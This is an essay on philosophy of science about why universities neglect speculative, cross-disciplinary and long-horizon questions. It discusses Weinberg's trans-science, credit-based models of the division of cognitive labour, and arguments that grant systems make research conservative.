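# Why academic disciplines neglect speculative, cross-disciplinary, long-horizon questions

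## What makes a question easy for universities to neglect

Universities divide research among disciplines, each with its own departments, journals, methods and shared standards for good work. Under this arrangement some questions are neglected, meaning that they receive little published attention relative to their apparent importance. A question seems more prone to neglect if present evidence cannot settle it, no single discipline can answer it, or the answer will take decades to arrive. *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (Currie, 2018) describes existential risks, particularly those from emerging technologies, as a "complex, obstinate challenge for scientific study". AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for civilization or humanity, is one such risk, and how universities treated it before 2015 is a test for any general account of neglect.

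### Speculative, cross-disciplinary and long-horizon questions

A question is speculative if researchers cannot settle it with existing data or with any experiment they know how to run and can afford to begin today, even a very slow one.

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated how many mice an experiment would need to detect the effect of low-dose radiation on mutation rates. In mice, 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time for part of the population, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

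Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of this kind, which people can ask in scientific terms but cannot answer with science. *Science and Trans-Science*, a reply in the journal *Minerva* with the same title as his paper, called the term useful but pointed out that it mixed inherently unanswerable questions with ones we don't yet know enough to answer. Speculative questions include both kinds, so some can stop being speculative when somebody invents a cheaper test.

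A cross-disciplinary question needs the knowledge or methods of several disciplines. Weinberg's example was whether a fleet of supersonic airliners, then under political debate in the United States, would cause additional skin cancer. The suspected mechanism was that nitric oxide in the engine exhaust would deplete stratospheric ozone, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause tumours. Engineers, atmospheric chemists and medical researchers each knew part of this chain.

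Long-horizon questions take decades to answer, longer than grants and promotion cycles last. One example is whether a very large dam has a hidden weakness. Such a dam may stay in service for 100 years, as Weinberg noted, and nobody will build a full-size prototype and wait a century before starting the next one.

A question can have any of these properties without the others. The mouse experiment falls within radiation genetics, and waiting does not help, because the obstacle is the number of mice. The dam question needs no second discipline or new method, since engineers can build the dam and watch it. Weinberg counted such cases as trans-scientific too, because the answer comes too late to guide the next design, so his term is broader than "speculative". In the airliner case, the effect of the exhaust on ozone was still controversial, but Weinberg considered the link between sunlight and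 skin cancer beyond dispute. That link connects the physics of radiation to medicine, but by then it was neither speculative nor long-horizon.

A single question can also have several of these properties. Engineers in Weinberg's day added up the failure rates of known components and put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. They had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor can fail. Checking the estimate directly might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which should produce about one accident if the estimate is right.

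### Departments, peer review and credit

Contemporary science is too complex for any individual, so communities of researchers divide its questions and methods among themselves. Philosophers call this the division of cognitive labor, and Weisberg, in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats it as essential to modern science. Universities organize this division mainly through disciplines, which are fairly young. Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, dates their arrival in the United States to between 1870 and 1915, together with the modern research university. Jacobs (2014), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, dates their ascendancy in their present form only to the end of the Second World War.

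The more ambitious definitions of a discipline, which Björn Hammarfelt collects in an encyclopedia article on the concept, concern organization rather than a subject matter such as living things or prices. In Stephen Turner's definition, people who hold a degree with a certain name occupy posts that allow them to award degrees with the same name, and departments at different universities exchange their graduates, so the discipline reproduces itself. Richard Whitley defines disciplines as units of control over a job market. Brint (2012), in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, likewise says that disciplines give a stable structure to national academic job markets, and also to undergraduate majors.

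A young researcher typically takes a doctorate in one department and then applies for posts in other departments of the same discipline. To get a post she needs publications, and journal editors send her manuscripts to specialists in the field, who advise whether to print them. Funders do much the same with her grant applications. Some years later her department decides whether to promote her, again with advice from specialists elsewhere. Along the way she accumulates credit, which is the recognition, citations, posts and grants that researchers receive for results their peers accept. Credit earned at one stage helps at the next, and members of her discipline judge her work at nearly every stage. According to *Academic disciplines and the economic organization of higher education*, peer review within disciplines reduces university managers' direct control over hiring and promotion. A university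 president who wants a question studied cannot simply order a department to value work on it.

In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell criticised "the ethnocentrism of disciplines", the tendency of departments and scholarly associations to favour their own kind, much as tribes or nations do. In Jacobs's account of the argument, the main effect is to draw attention toward the core of each field. A question that lies between two cores is then peripheral to both. Jacobs himself defends disciplines. He observes that the era of disciplinary influence coincided with the greatest advances in knowledge so far, and he wants to know why disciplines have worked so well before anyone dismantles them. The coincidence doesn't show that disciplines caused the advances, but it is a reason not to treat every gap they leave as a malfunction.

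Each property might make a question easy for universities to neglect. If a question is speculative, reviewers may have nothing to check a result against. If it is cross-disciplinary, there may be no department that would hire someone to work on it. Work on a long-horizon question may earn credit only after the promotion committee has met. These are conjectures, and we need evidence to tell whether any of them matters much.

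### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose an outsider searches the literature for some alarming possibility and finds almost nothing. At least four histories could lie behind the gap:

- Nobody considered the question.
- People considered it and said nothing.
- People dismissed it in passing, without setting out an argument.
- People examined it and published a rebuttal.

A question may generate few further papers after a published rebuttal because it looks settled. The rebuttal counts as attention, however brief, so only the other three histories are cases of neglect.

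A scare about a particle accelerator involved more than one of these. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people worried that it would create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, then added, apparently as an afterthought, that collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new stable form of matter. Most imaginable strangelets would be harmless, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a sufficiently stable one with negative charge could start a chain reaction and, in the worst case, destroy the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible" and did not elaborate.

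After many press enquiries, Wilczek joined Jaffe, Sandweiss and others in writing a formal assessment, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. It considered black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay, and concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" every candidate mechanism. Part of the case was that if collisions of this kind could destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have done it long ago. Wilczek had earlier dismissed the strangelet scenario in passing as "not plausible", and his conclusion stayed the same, but the review gave other people reasoning they could check. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* identified possible flaws in the limits on the risk that physicists had drawn from observation, though it left the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets intact.

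What happened before 1999 is less clear. The RHIC review remarks that someone could have raised the strangelet scenario before earlier heavy-ion programmes began at CERN and at Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS, which suggests that nobody had done so publicly. But physicists already knew about strangelets. The reference list of *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) includes a 1997 paper from an AGS experiment that searched for strange quark matter. The experimenters may never have considered that strangelets might be dangerous, or they may have discussed it informally and seen no reason to write anything down, and the published record would look the same either way.

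It is hard to document cases where researchers considered a question and then left it out, but genetics offers an approximation. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) compared the genes that large screening experiments had flagged with the genes that the resulting papers named in their titles and abstracts. Fifteen studies using CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, flagged 9,268 genes but named only 18 in their titles and abstracts. No abstract has room for thousands of names, so the small number proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that those 18 were already significantly better studied than the flagged genes as a whole. The experimenters had the other genes in their data but left them out of the most visible part of the paper. Studying those genes was hardly speculative, cross-disciplinary or long-horizon, so a question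 can be neglected without having any of these properties.

*Undone Science*, a sociology of science paper by Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), classifies such gaps using three terms from the sociologist Gross. "Nescience" is ignorance that nobody is aware of, as when nobody has considered the question. "Nonknowledge" is a known gap that people think worth filling, while "negative knowledge" is a known gap that they consider dangerous or not worth the trouble. The last two differ only in how people judge the gap, and *Undone Science* stresses that groups can disagree. For example, a social movement may see nonknowledge where a research community sees negative knowledge.

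### Neglect needs a baseline

Most conceivable questions receive no papers and deserve none. Calling a question neglected requires an estimate of how much attention it would receive if attention followed importance. All the obvious ways of making that estimate have serious weaknesses.

Paper counts are the most popular measure of neglect. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes a bar chart of how many papers the Scopus database listed in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction came last. Bostrom's notes somewhat weaken this evidence by granting that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks without using the general term. For example, he cites a report from the wartime atomic bomb project on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Its title does not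 contain the words "human extinction", though he suggests it may be the first quantitative assessment of that risk.

The result also depends on the search terms. A blog post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), repeated the exercise on Google Scholar for work since 2018. Dung beetles had 1,830 results and "human extinction" had 449, a ratio of about four to one. Adding the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940 and cut the ratio to about two to one. A keyword count can also miss relevant papers while including irrelevant ones. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) ran a far more careful search for the two added phrases and found 3,437 documents, but they say the relevant literature is much larger. They also had to discard groups of papers that used "existential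 risk" in an unrelated sense, for instance about a patient's illness.

Counting by topic can also hide a neglected question within a busy topic. Frickel and colleagues describe communities living beside refineries in California and Louisiana. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sample for 24 hours every sixth day and compare averages with legal standards. Residents wanted to know about the short bursts of pollution when a plant flares or has an accident, so they began collecting air in cheap devices known as buckets. A count of air-quality measurements would have shown plenty of activity, but not that the residents' question was being neglected.

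Funding is also a poor measure of neglect, because some work costs more than other work. A philosopher with a salary and a library may give a question as much thought as researchers in a laboratory with a hundred times the budget. Funding also reflects funders' priorities, so it cannot show how much attention a question deserves if funders themselves may be overlooking it.

That leaves comparison with other topics, which works only if the topics are alike. Dung beetles and human extinction are not alike, because a zoologist can collect beetles. Genes are much more comparable with one another, and *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) measures attention to them by both publications and federal funding. Genetics even has partial measures of importance that do not depend on past attention. Richardson and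 colleagues cite a list of promising targets for Alzheimer's disease from a US National Institutes of Health programme, and report that 44 per cent of the genes on it had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

However, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* warns that the pandemic literature was passing over relevant genes, but acknowledges that the importance of each gene was not yet known. According to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, genes that receive little attention tend to be harder to study by standard methods, so part of the shortfall may be a reasonable response to that difficulty.

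The problem is much worse for speculative questions than for genes. No experiment ranks possible catastrophes, and Bostrom concedes that estimates of total existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement. People who think a danger is imaginary will not agree that anyone has neglected it. The definition of neglect therefore uses apparent importance, meaning how much the question would matter if the claim behind it were true, given that nobody has shown it to be false. One can then call a question neglected without first deciding that the people who raised it were right.

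### Causes and evidence

Any neglected claim raises two questions: what caused the neglect, and what we can infer from it about whether the claim is true. People often confuse them, usually by assuming that a good answer to the first also settles the second. Suppose an investigator finds that physicists ignore some hazard because no journal would print a paper on it and no department would hire its author. That explanation may be entirely correct, but some of those physicists may also have thought the hazard through in private and found nothing in it. In that case, their silence carries information about whether the hazard is real, even though journals and departments would have kept them quiet anyway.

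## How the pursuit of credit spreads scientists over questions

The best-known models of credit imply that the pursuit of it can spread scientists over different questions. A scientist who wants recognition has some reason to avoid a crowded question, because many others are competing for the same recognition. But scientists also need posts and grants, which gives them reason to work on whatever their colleagues already value, so the pursuit of credit may also lead them to neglect some questions. Whether avoiding crowds ever leads anyone to a neglected question depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook in the models' mathematics.

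### Kitcher's model of a prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of perfectly rational scientists might do its job badly. Suppose the evidence slightly favours one of two rival theories. If each scientist wants to work on the true theory, they will all choose the favoured one, and nobody will work on the other, which may well be correct. Geology in the 1920s and 1930s is Kitcher's example of a community that avoided this. Geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if they were being unreasonable.

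Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and have two methods for finding it. If n chemists use method i, it succeeds with probability p_i(n). This probability is zero when nobody uses the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that he calls the method's intrinsic prospects. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one method can work. If n of the N chemists use method 1 and the rest use method 2, the community's chance of success is then p1(n) + p2(N − n), and the best division of labour maximizes this sum.

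Chemists who simply choose the method with the better prospects all end up on the same one. Kitcher compares them with chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each of its n users expects credit of p_i(n)/n. A chemist on method 1 will therefore switch if

p2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p1(n)/n,

and the community settles down once nobody on either method would gain by moving.

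As an illustration with invented numbers, take ten scientists, with p1(n) = 0.7n/(n + 1) and p2(n) = 0.25n/(n + 1).

| On the better method | On the other method | Expected credit each, better method | Expected credit each, other method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.064 | – | 63.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 75.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 78.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 80.0% |
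| 6 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.117 | 0.042 | 79.2% |

When eight scientists use the better method and two use the other, nobody gains by switching. A scientist who left the better method would be the third on the other, and their expected credit would fall from 0.078 to 0.063. One who moved the opposite way would be the ninth on the better method, and their expected credit would fall from 0.083 to 0.070. At every other split somebody gains by switching, so credit seekers end up at 8 and 2. Their combined chance of success is then about one percentage point below the best possible, which comes from a split of 7 and 3 or 6 and 4. If all ten choose the better method, it is about sixteen points below the best.

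Kitcher's own results are more general. He considers success functions of the form p_i(1 − e^(−kn)), where p_i is the method's ceiling, n is the number of workers using it and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. A community of N workers should then divide its labour whenever ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN, that is, if the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly or their prospects are close. When k is large, prize seekers settle near n = p1N/(p1 + p2) for the first method, roughly in proportion to the two methods' prospects. This gives the community close to the best available chance of success if the better method is only slightly better. He gets a similar result for rival theories, where the prize is being remembered as an early champion of the winning theory.

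All of this shows that credit could divide a scientific community's work sensibly, but it is much weaker evidence that credit has done so. Du Toit may have persisted because he wanted to be famous or because he thought the geophysicists were wrong, and Kitcher lists perseverance and national loyalty among the other motives that might have the same effect.

### The priority rule

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the runners-up were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains this rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), describe his comparison of the rule with an alternative called Marge, which rewards scientists according to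 how much each adds to their project's probability of success. The priority rule directs more people to the project with the higher maximum chance of success than Marge does, and Strevens argues that this is closer to the best allocation.

In the illustration above, Marge would do slightly better than an equal chance at the prize, because it would split the ten scientists 7 and 3 or 6 and 4. This assumes that at most one method can work. If the two methods could succeed independently, a second discovery of the same structure would add nothing, so the best split would lean further toward the stronger method. With these numbers, the best split would narrowly be 8 and 2.

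Scientists can respond to such incentives only if they know what everyone else is doing and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that they do. In their simulations, 500 scientists rewarded under Marge chose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach it. Each scientist could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance, which represents who talks to whom. When that distance was 24 units, enough to see everyone, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results. At 12 units most scientists worked on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who cannot see how crowded the easier project is will overestimate what she would add to it. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make the herding worse, because it already draws people toward the stronger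 project.

In some runs, the scientists also disagreed about how easy the projects were. Some again ended up on the easier project when they should have been on the harder one, between 1 and 7 per cent in one set of runs and nearly 12 per cent in another. With only 50 scientists the error reversed, and about 17 per cent wrongly ended up on the harder project.

Muldoon and Weisberg have a more basic objection to the probabilities. A method for finding the structure of a molecule either rests on sound assumptions or it doesn't, so its real chance of success ought to be one or zero, and any figure in between must be a subjective estimate. Scientists may agree on such estimates if similar projects have a track record, but they have no obvious reason to agree when the concepts and approaches are new. Speculative questions often involve new concepts and approaches, so researchers deciding whether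 to take one up may have little basis for calculating their chance of success.

### What the prize takes for granted

Kitcher's chemists all want to solve the same problem, can recognise a correct answer, and have an audience ready to award the prize. Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, surveys the models that followed Kitcher's and finds that they all assume an objective fixed in advance and shared by the whole community. This assumption suits a race for the structure of DNA much better than it suits a question that no discipline regards as its own.

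Scientists' choice of method also depends on whether their peers would recognise a correct answer. Suppose, in the same illustration, that peers would recognise one from the second method only half the time. The first person to try that method would then expect credit of 0.0625, down from 0.125. This is less than the 0.0636 they would expect as one of ten on the better method, so nobody moves. The chance of finding the structure falls back to 63.6 per cent, even though the second method is as likely to work as before.

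Speculative, cross-disciplinary and long-horizon questions may all earn scientists less credit, because peers may be unable to check the answer in time or may recognise only part of it. In Weinberg's airliner example, an atmospheric chemist could earn credit from other chemists for working out what the exhaust did to ozone, but it is unclear which discipline would have rewarded anyone for working out the whole chain of effects from engines to tumours.

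If the discount applied equally to both methods, the ten scientists would still divide 8 and 2, but all of them would expect less credit, and some might prefer to move to another question. Kitcher's basic model cannot represent this because it fixes the number of people working on the molecule. He mentions the allocation of scientists between fields only at the end of his paper, where he remarks that difficulties of retraining may interfere with it. Credit can therefore spread people well over the methods for answering one question and still leave nobody working on a neighboring question.

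### The entry threshold

In the first illustration, having other scientists working on the same question always lowers a scientist's expected credit, because she has to share the prize. But they can also raise it, because a researcher who works on a question alone has few people to referee her papers, cite them or hire her. If this effect is strong enough, the question has an entry threshold, which is the number of people who must already be working on it before another scientist would benefit from joining them.

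As a second illustration, again with invented numbers, suppose a researcher expects credit of 0.10 in an established topic, however many others work there, and 0.4n/(n + 10) in a new topic where n people already work. With nobody in the new topic, she would get nothing by moving. With three people there she would get 0.092, so she stays where she is, but with four she would get 0.114, so she moves. The entry threshold is therefore four, and each arrival then makes the topic more attractive to the next researcher. The formula leaves out the crowding that would eventually occur in a real topic.

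An empty field is stable because the first person to enter would be worse off. A field of five is also stable, since each member has four colleagues and expects 0.114, so none of them wants to leave. A field of four is unstable. A fifth person would gain by joining, but the existing members have only three colleagues each and would do better to leave, so the field's future depends on who moves first. The same question can therefore support a lasting field or none, even if researchers have the same motives and opinions of the question in both cases.

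The closest match in Kitcher's paper is a second family of success functions, in which a method's chance of success rises slowly with its first few users, faster once it has a critical mass, and slowly again near its ceiling. A single chemist who leaves the popular method may then improve the other's chances so little that her expected credit falls. If the second method has poor prospects or the community is very large, the prize seekers can all get stuck on one method, as the high-minded chemists did. Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move at once, as when a laboratory director changes direction and brings her graduate students along. In the second illustration, a group of five would be large enough.

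### Standards that reward company

*Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) extends the idea that scientists benefit when others join them. It borrows from the economics of network industries, in which a product such as an operating system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so a better new product may still fail to attract users. In science, the equivalent of the product is a standard, which determines what the problems are, how people should solve them, what counts as a solution and how big the prize is. Scientists who share a standard compete with one another, as Kitcher described, but they also have a common interest in recruiting others, because more adopters mean bigger prizes. The paper treats Kitcher's model as the special case in which everyone has the same standard.

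In their model, each scientist scores every standard as p + cE. Here p is her liking for the standard, a random number between 0 and 1. E is the standard's share of all output so far, with older work counting for less, and c is the weight she puts on that share, called the strength of increasing returns. In every period she contributes to the standard with the highest score, which raises its output and makes it more attractive in the next period.

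The simulation had 1,000 scientists and five standards. When c was zero, the standards stayed roughly equal in size. With a larger c, one grew larger than the others, and small initial differences determined which. When c was 1 or more, every scientist eventually adopted the leading standard and stayed with it. They stayed because that standard then had all the output, so its E was 1 and it scored at least 1 with every scientist, while a standard with no output can never score more than 1.

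Turnover weakened this effect. In De Langhe and Greiff's model, old scientists died and newcomers were assigned to standards in proportion to each standard's size, as if they started out where their teachers worked. As long as c was below 1, each dominant standard was eventually replaced by another. In a further version, scientists grew attached to the methods they had learned, which slowed everything down. At c = 1, the community took an average of 392 periods to converge on one standard, compared with 66 without such attachments.

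Unlike this model, the second illustration leaves out personal liking. If there are two standards and one has all the output, a scientist will still choose the other if she prefers it by more than c. With likings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proportion of such scientists is (1 − c)²/2, which is 12.5 per cent when c is 0.5 and only 0.5 per cent when c is 0.9. A few enthusiasts can therefore start a field that ambitious people would avoid. In the second illustration, four researchers who cared enough about the new topic to accept less credit would make it worthwhile for a fifth who cared only about credit.

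De Langhe and Greiff do not estimate c for any real discipline, though they mention that one could link the model to publication data. They also fix the number of standards at the start, so nobody can found a new one. De Langhe's later paper, *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), removes this restriction because, he argues, developing a new theory uses the same labour as extending an old one. The utility of contributing to a theory is now (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where A is the number of people currently working on it, P is the number of contributions ever made to it, and α measures how much a contributor benefits from others working on the same theory. Scientists join a popular theory, but as contributions accumulate there is less left to discover, and some leave to start a new one. This cycle repeats, so no theory dominates forever.

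This makes neglect look temporary, but that is partly a result of the formula. A theory with no adopters and no past contributions has a utility of 1, so founding one is worth something even if nobody else is working on it. In the second illustration, the first to arrive gets nothing. The more a question depends on an audience that doesn't yet exist, the more it resembles that illustration, and the longer it might be before anyone starts working on it.

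### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, leave out the prize and ask how different habits of search affect a community. They model a research topic as a landscape. Each patch is an approach, which combines a research question with the instruments, methods and background theories a scientist might use to investigate it. The height of the patch is the significance of what the approach would reveal. In their simulations, the landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 patches, with two hills on an otherwise flat plain and opposite edges joined. Scientists start on the plain and know only about the patches they have visited or are next to.

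Some scientists, the controls, ignore everyone else and keep going as long as they are moving uphill, occasionally changing direction at random. Followers look at the eight neighbouring patches and prefer the most significant one that somebody has already visited, provided it is more significant than their own. Mavericks prefer unvisited patches and turn back if the ground starts to fall.

The mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, taking 80 cycles on average. Ten controls found both in 95 per cent of runs, but their median time was 2,553 cycles. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12 per cent of runs. Many followers never reached a hill, because they circled one another's trails or followed their own. Four hundred mavericks explored 90 per cent of the significant patches within 200 cycles, whereas 400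 followers had explored 17 per cent after 1,000.

Mixed communities are more relevant to neglect, since most real researchers probably aren't mavericks. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of significant patches explored from 7 to 15 per cent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon take the larger gain in the bigger group as a sign that mavericks also led followers to places they would not have found alone. They further assume that being a maverick is harder, because a maverick cannot borrow her neighbours' techniques and equipment and would suffer professionally and personally for her choice. They therefore suggest that the best community contains a few mavericks and many followers.

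In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) report serious problems with these results. They inspected the computer code and report errors in two of the three strategies. Under the published rule, for example, a control walks in a straight line across the plain, but the program made her stand still 98 per cent of the time. Scientists who walked in straight lines without trying to climb found both peaks in 1,855 steps on average, against 6,075 for the original controls. Scientists who wandered at random on the plain and climbed when they reached a hill needed only 249. They also tried more rugged landscapes, where learning from others helped only in particular circumstances. It may be impossible to know in advance whether a real topic is like that.

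*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the agents' rules could greatly alter the outcome. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) objects that the original model makes a community made up only of mavericks look best, which she attributes to implausible modelling choices. In her own version of the landscape, a mixture of explorers and followers helps, within limits. It therefore remains plausible that a few unconventional researchers can open up territory for many others, but the original simulations support this idea less than they seemed to.

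Recognition is not a problem in any of these landscapes, because everyone agrees on how significant each approach is, and a maverick who reaches a peak gets its full value even if she is alone there. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that this agreement is an idealization. Their simulated scientists also follow fixed rules whatever the consequences, so the simulations cannot show whether a system of credit would produce any mavericks.

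### The missing funder

Chemists in Kitcher's model can change methods freely, and scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model can move just as freely between approaches. Bedessem reports that the philosopher Viola criticised all such models for leaving out the agencies and governments that decide which projects to fund. Avin later added a central funder to the landscape model and compared several ways of choosing projects, such as by estimated significance or by lottery. The lottery sometimes led to the greatest total significance, depending on the size of the landscape.

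A funder can cancel the incentive that Kitcher's argument relies on. In the first illustration, the lone scientist on the second method expects nearly twice as much credit as she would get from the method everyone else uses. But if she needs a grant, she must first persuade a panel whose members may well use that other method.

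## Why cautious research programmes multiply

Grant panels are a fairly recent obstacle to speculative research. Until the nineteenth century, most people who studied nature did not need their colleagues' approval to continue, because few of them were paid to do it. Stanford (2015) argues in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that scientists have since lost much of their freedom to challenge accepted theory. In his view, they now mostly do conservative research, which stays close to established questions and methods and usually yields a publishable result.

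### Patrons, panels and large laboratories

Stanford came to this subject through a dispute about whether successful scientific theories are likely to be true. He thinks scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine serious alternatives that the evidence of their day also supported, and that today's scientists are probably failing too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that a modern scientific community might do better than earlier ones, since it is much larger and information moves through it more freely. Stanford answers that three historical changes had the opposite effect.

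The earliest cause was the professionalization of science in the mid-nineteenth century. Before then, most scientists were gentlemen with private incomes or aristocratic patrons. Patrons sometimes imposed conditions, but few knew enough science to dictate a theory or method, and they wanted different things, so they didn't push all scientists in the same direction. Professional scientists' income depended on what their colleagues thought of their work, which gave them all a reason to respect the same opinions.

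After the Second World War, the state began to pay for research through competitive proposals. According to *The Changing Temptations of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the US National Science Foundation, created in 1950, gave individual scientists grants for time-limited projects, and reviewers could weigh the applicant's record as well as the project. Stanford sees this change as a sharper break than professionalization. A nineteenth-century professor had to impress colleagues with his results but could get those results however he liked, while a grant applicant has to convince a panel before she begins. He concedes that researchers often use money from one grant to start work on the next idea. They cannot do this indefinitely with an idea no panel will fund, because the money runs out.

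The third change is the growth of large laboratories, in which a senior scientist wins the grants and junior scientists carry out the work. If she takes up an unorthodox project and her next application fails, her students and postdocs suffer too. Stanford supports this with figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a project on their own NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. He also cites a survey at a Texas cancer centre, where 31.4 per cent of graduate students and postdocs said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their data did not support it.

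These figures are good evidence that young biomedical researchers were waiting longer for independence, at least until 2003. It is less clear that they would have used that independence for unorthodox work. Stanford relies here on Thomas Kuhn's view that fundamental changes in science tend to come from people who are young or new to a field. He also collects many complaints that grant review is conservative, but admits that disappointed applicants might be expected to complain, so he gives more weight to administrators such as Raynard Kington, who said while acting director of the NIH that its system probably discouraged the funding of "really transformative research". This is informed opinion, but it does not measure how many unorthodox theories scientists were developing before and after each change.

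The bias may also be older than Stanford's history suggests. Heinze and Muench (2016) describe Michael Polanyi's argument that scientific institutions in general tend to favour refining existing knowledge over seeking new knowledge. The bias may also do little harm if accepted theories are roughly right. In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén recounts Stanford's argument that people who believe this have little reason to encourage a search for radical alternatives. Stanford accepts that modern scientific communities are almost certainly better than earlier ones at testing and applying theories, and that funding more research that experts consider misguided would mean funding more failures.

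Stanford's argument is about rivals to accepted theories, but a neglected question need not involve one. Someone who asks whether a new technology could cause a catastrophe may accept every theory in the textbooks. His historical account applies to her only if dependence on peers discourages unfamiliar questions as well as unorthodox answers.

### Cold and hot searches

Adrian Currie makes that extension in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*. He compares researchers to molecules, which move slowly when cold and leap erratically when hot. A cold search methodically tries solutions close to what the researcher already expects to work, and a hot search jumps to distant ones. Most people who are asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, which is a cold search. But the sequence could also be the odd primes with a 1 in front, which would make the next number 11.

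A community can search widely even if each member searches cautiously, provided that they start far apart. One might hope that a university with many disciplines, each thorough within its own area, would work roughly this way. But researchers might still take a long time to reach a question far from all of their starting points.

Currie builds on Stanford's history and adds several other reasons to expect cold searches. Funders like applicants to say in advance what they will find. The best-regarded journals in a discipline mostly publish work on its central questions, and open interest in a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's reputation. Jobs are also scarce. Currie cites a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, three quarters of whom intended to make a career in science, although only 3 or 4% of British PhD students will get a permanent university post. People with such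 poor odds may avoid research that could worsen them. Currie presents this as an informal argument and calls his list of causes speculative, so these are hypotheses about what rewards cold searching.

Currie's main example of a subject that needs hot searches is existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The risks from emerging technologies have no precedent, so researchers cannot extrapolate from earlier cases. The systems involved are also hard to study in isolation. An extreme solar flare, for instance, would disable satellites, and the consequences would depend on how trade, transport, health care and politics affected one another as they failed. Researchers do not know which dangers count as existential risks, or even which disciplines they will need. They also have few known solutions from which to start a cold search.

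Currie allows that cold searching may be the best strategy in most cases. He sees conservatism as a problem only where the incentives do not suit the subject. Some existential risks may not require much hot searching. For example, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave geological traces, so scientists can estimate how often they occur.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Currie admits that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. If most distant ideas are worthless, a community could search hotter and learn less, so hot searches will not necessarily succeed where cold ones fail. Second, he recommends palaeontology and conservation biology as models for studying existential risk, because palaeontologists speculate productively from poor evidence and conservation biologists combine many kinds of expertise. But both are established academic fields,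 so whatever discourages hot searches in universities has evidently not prevented them everywhere.

### What chemists chose to study

Biomedical chemistry provides some data on how cautiously scientists choose what to study. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, a preprint of a 2015 article in the *American Sociological Review*), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if they appeared in the same article. Of the links in new articles between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent repeated a link already in the network, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical that nobody had studied before.

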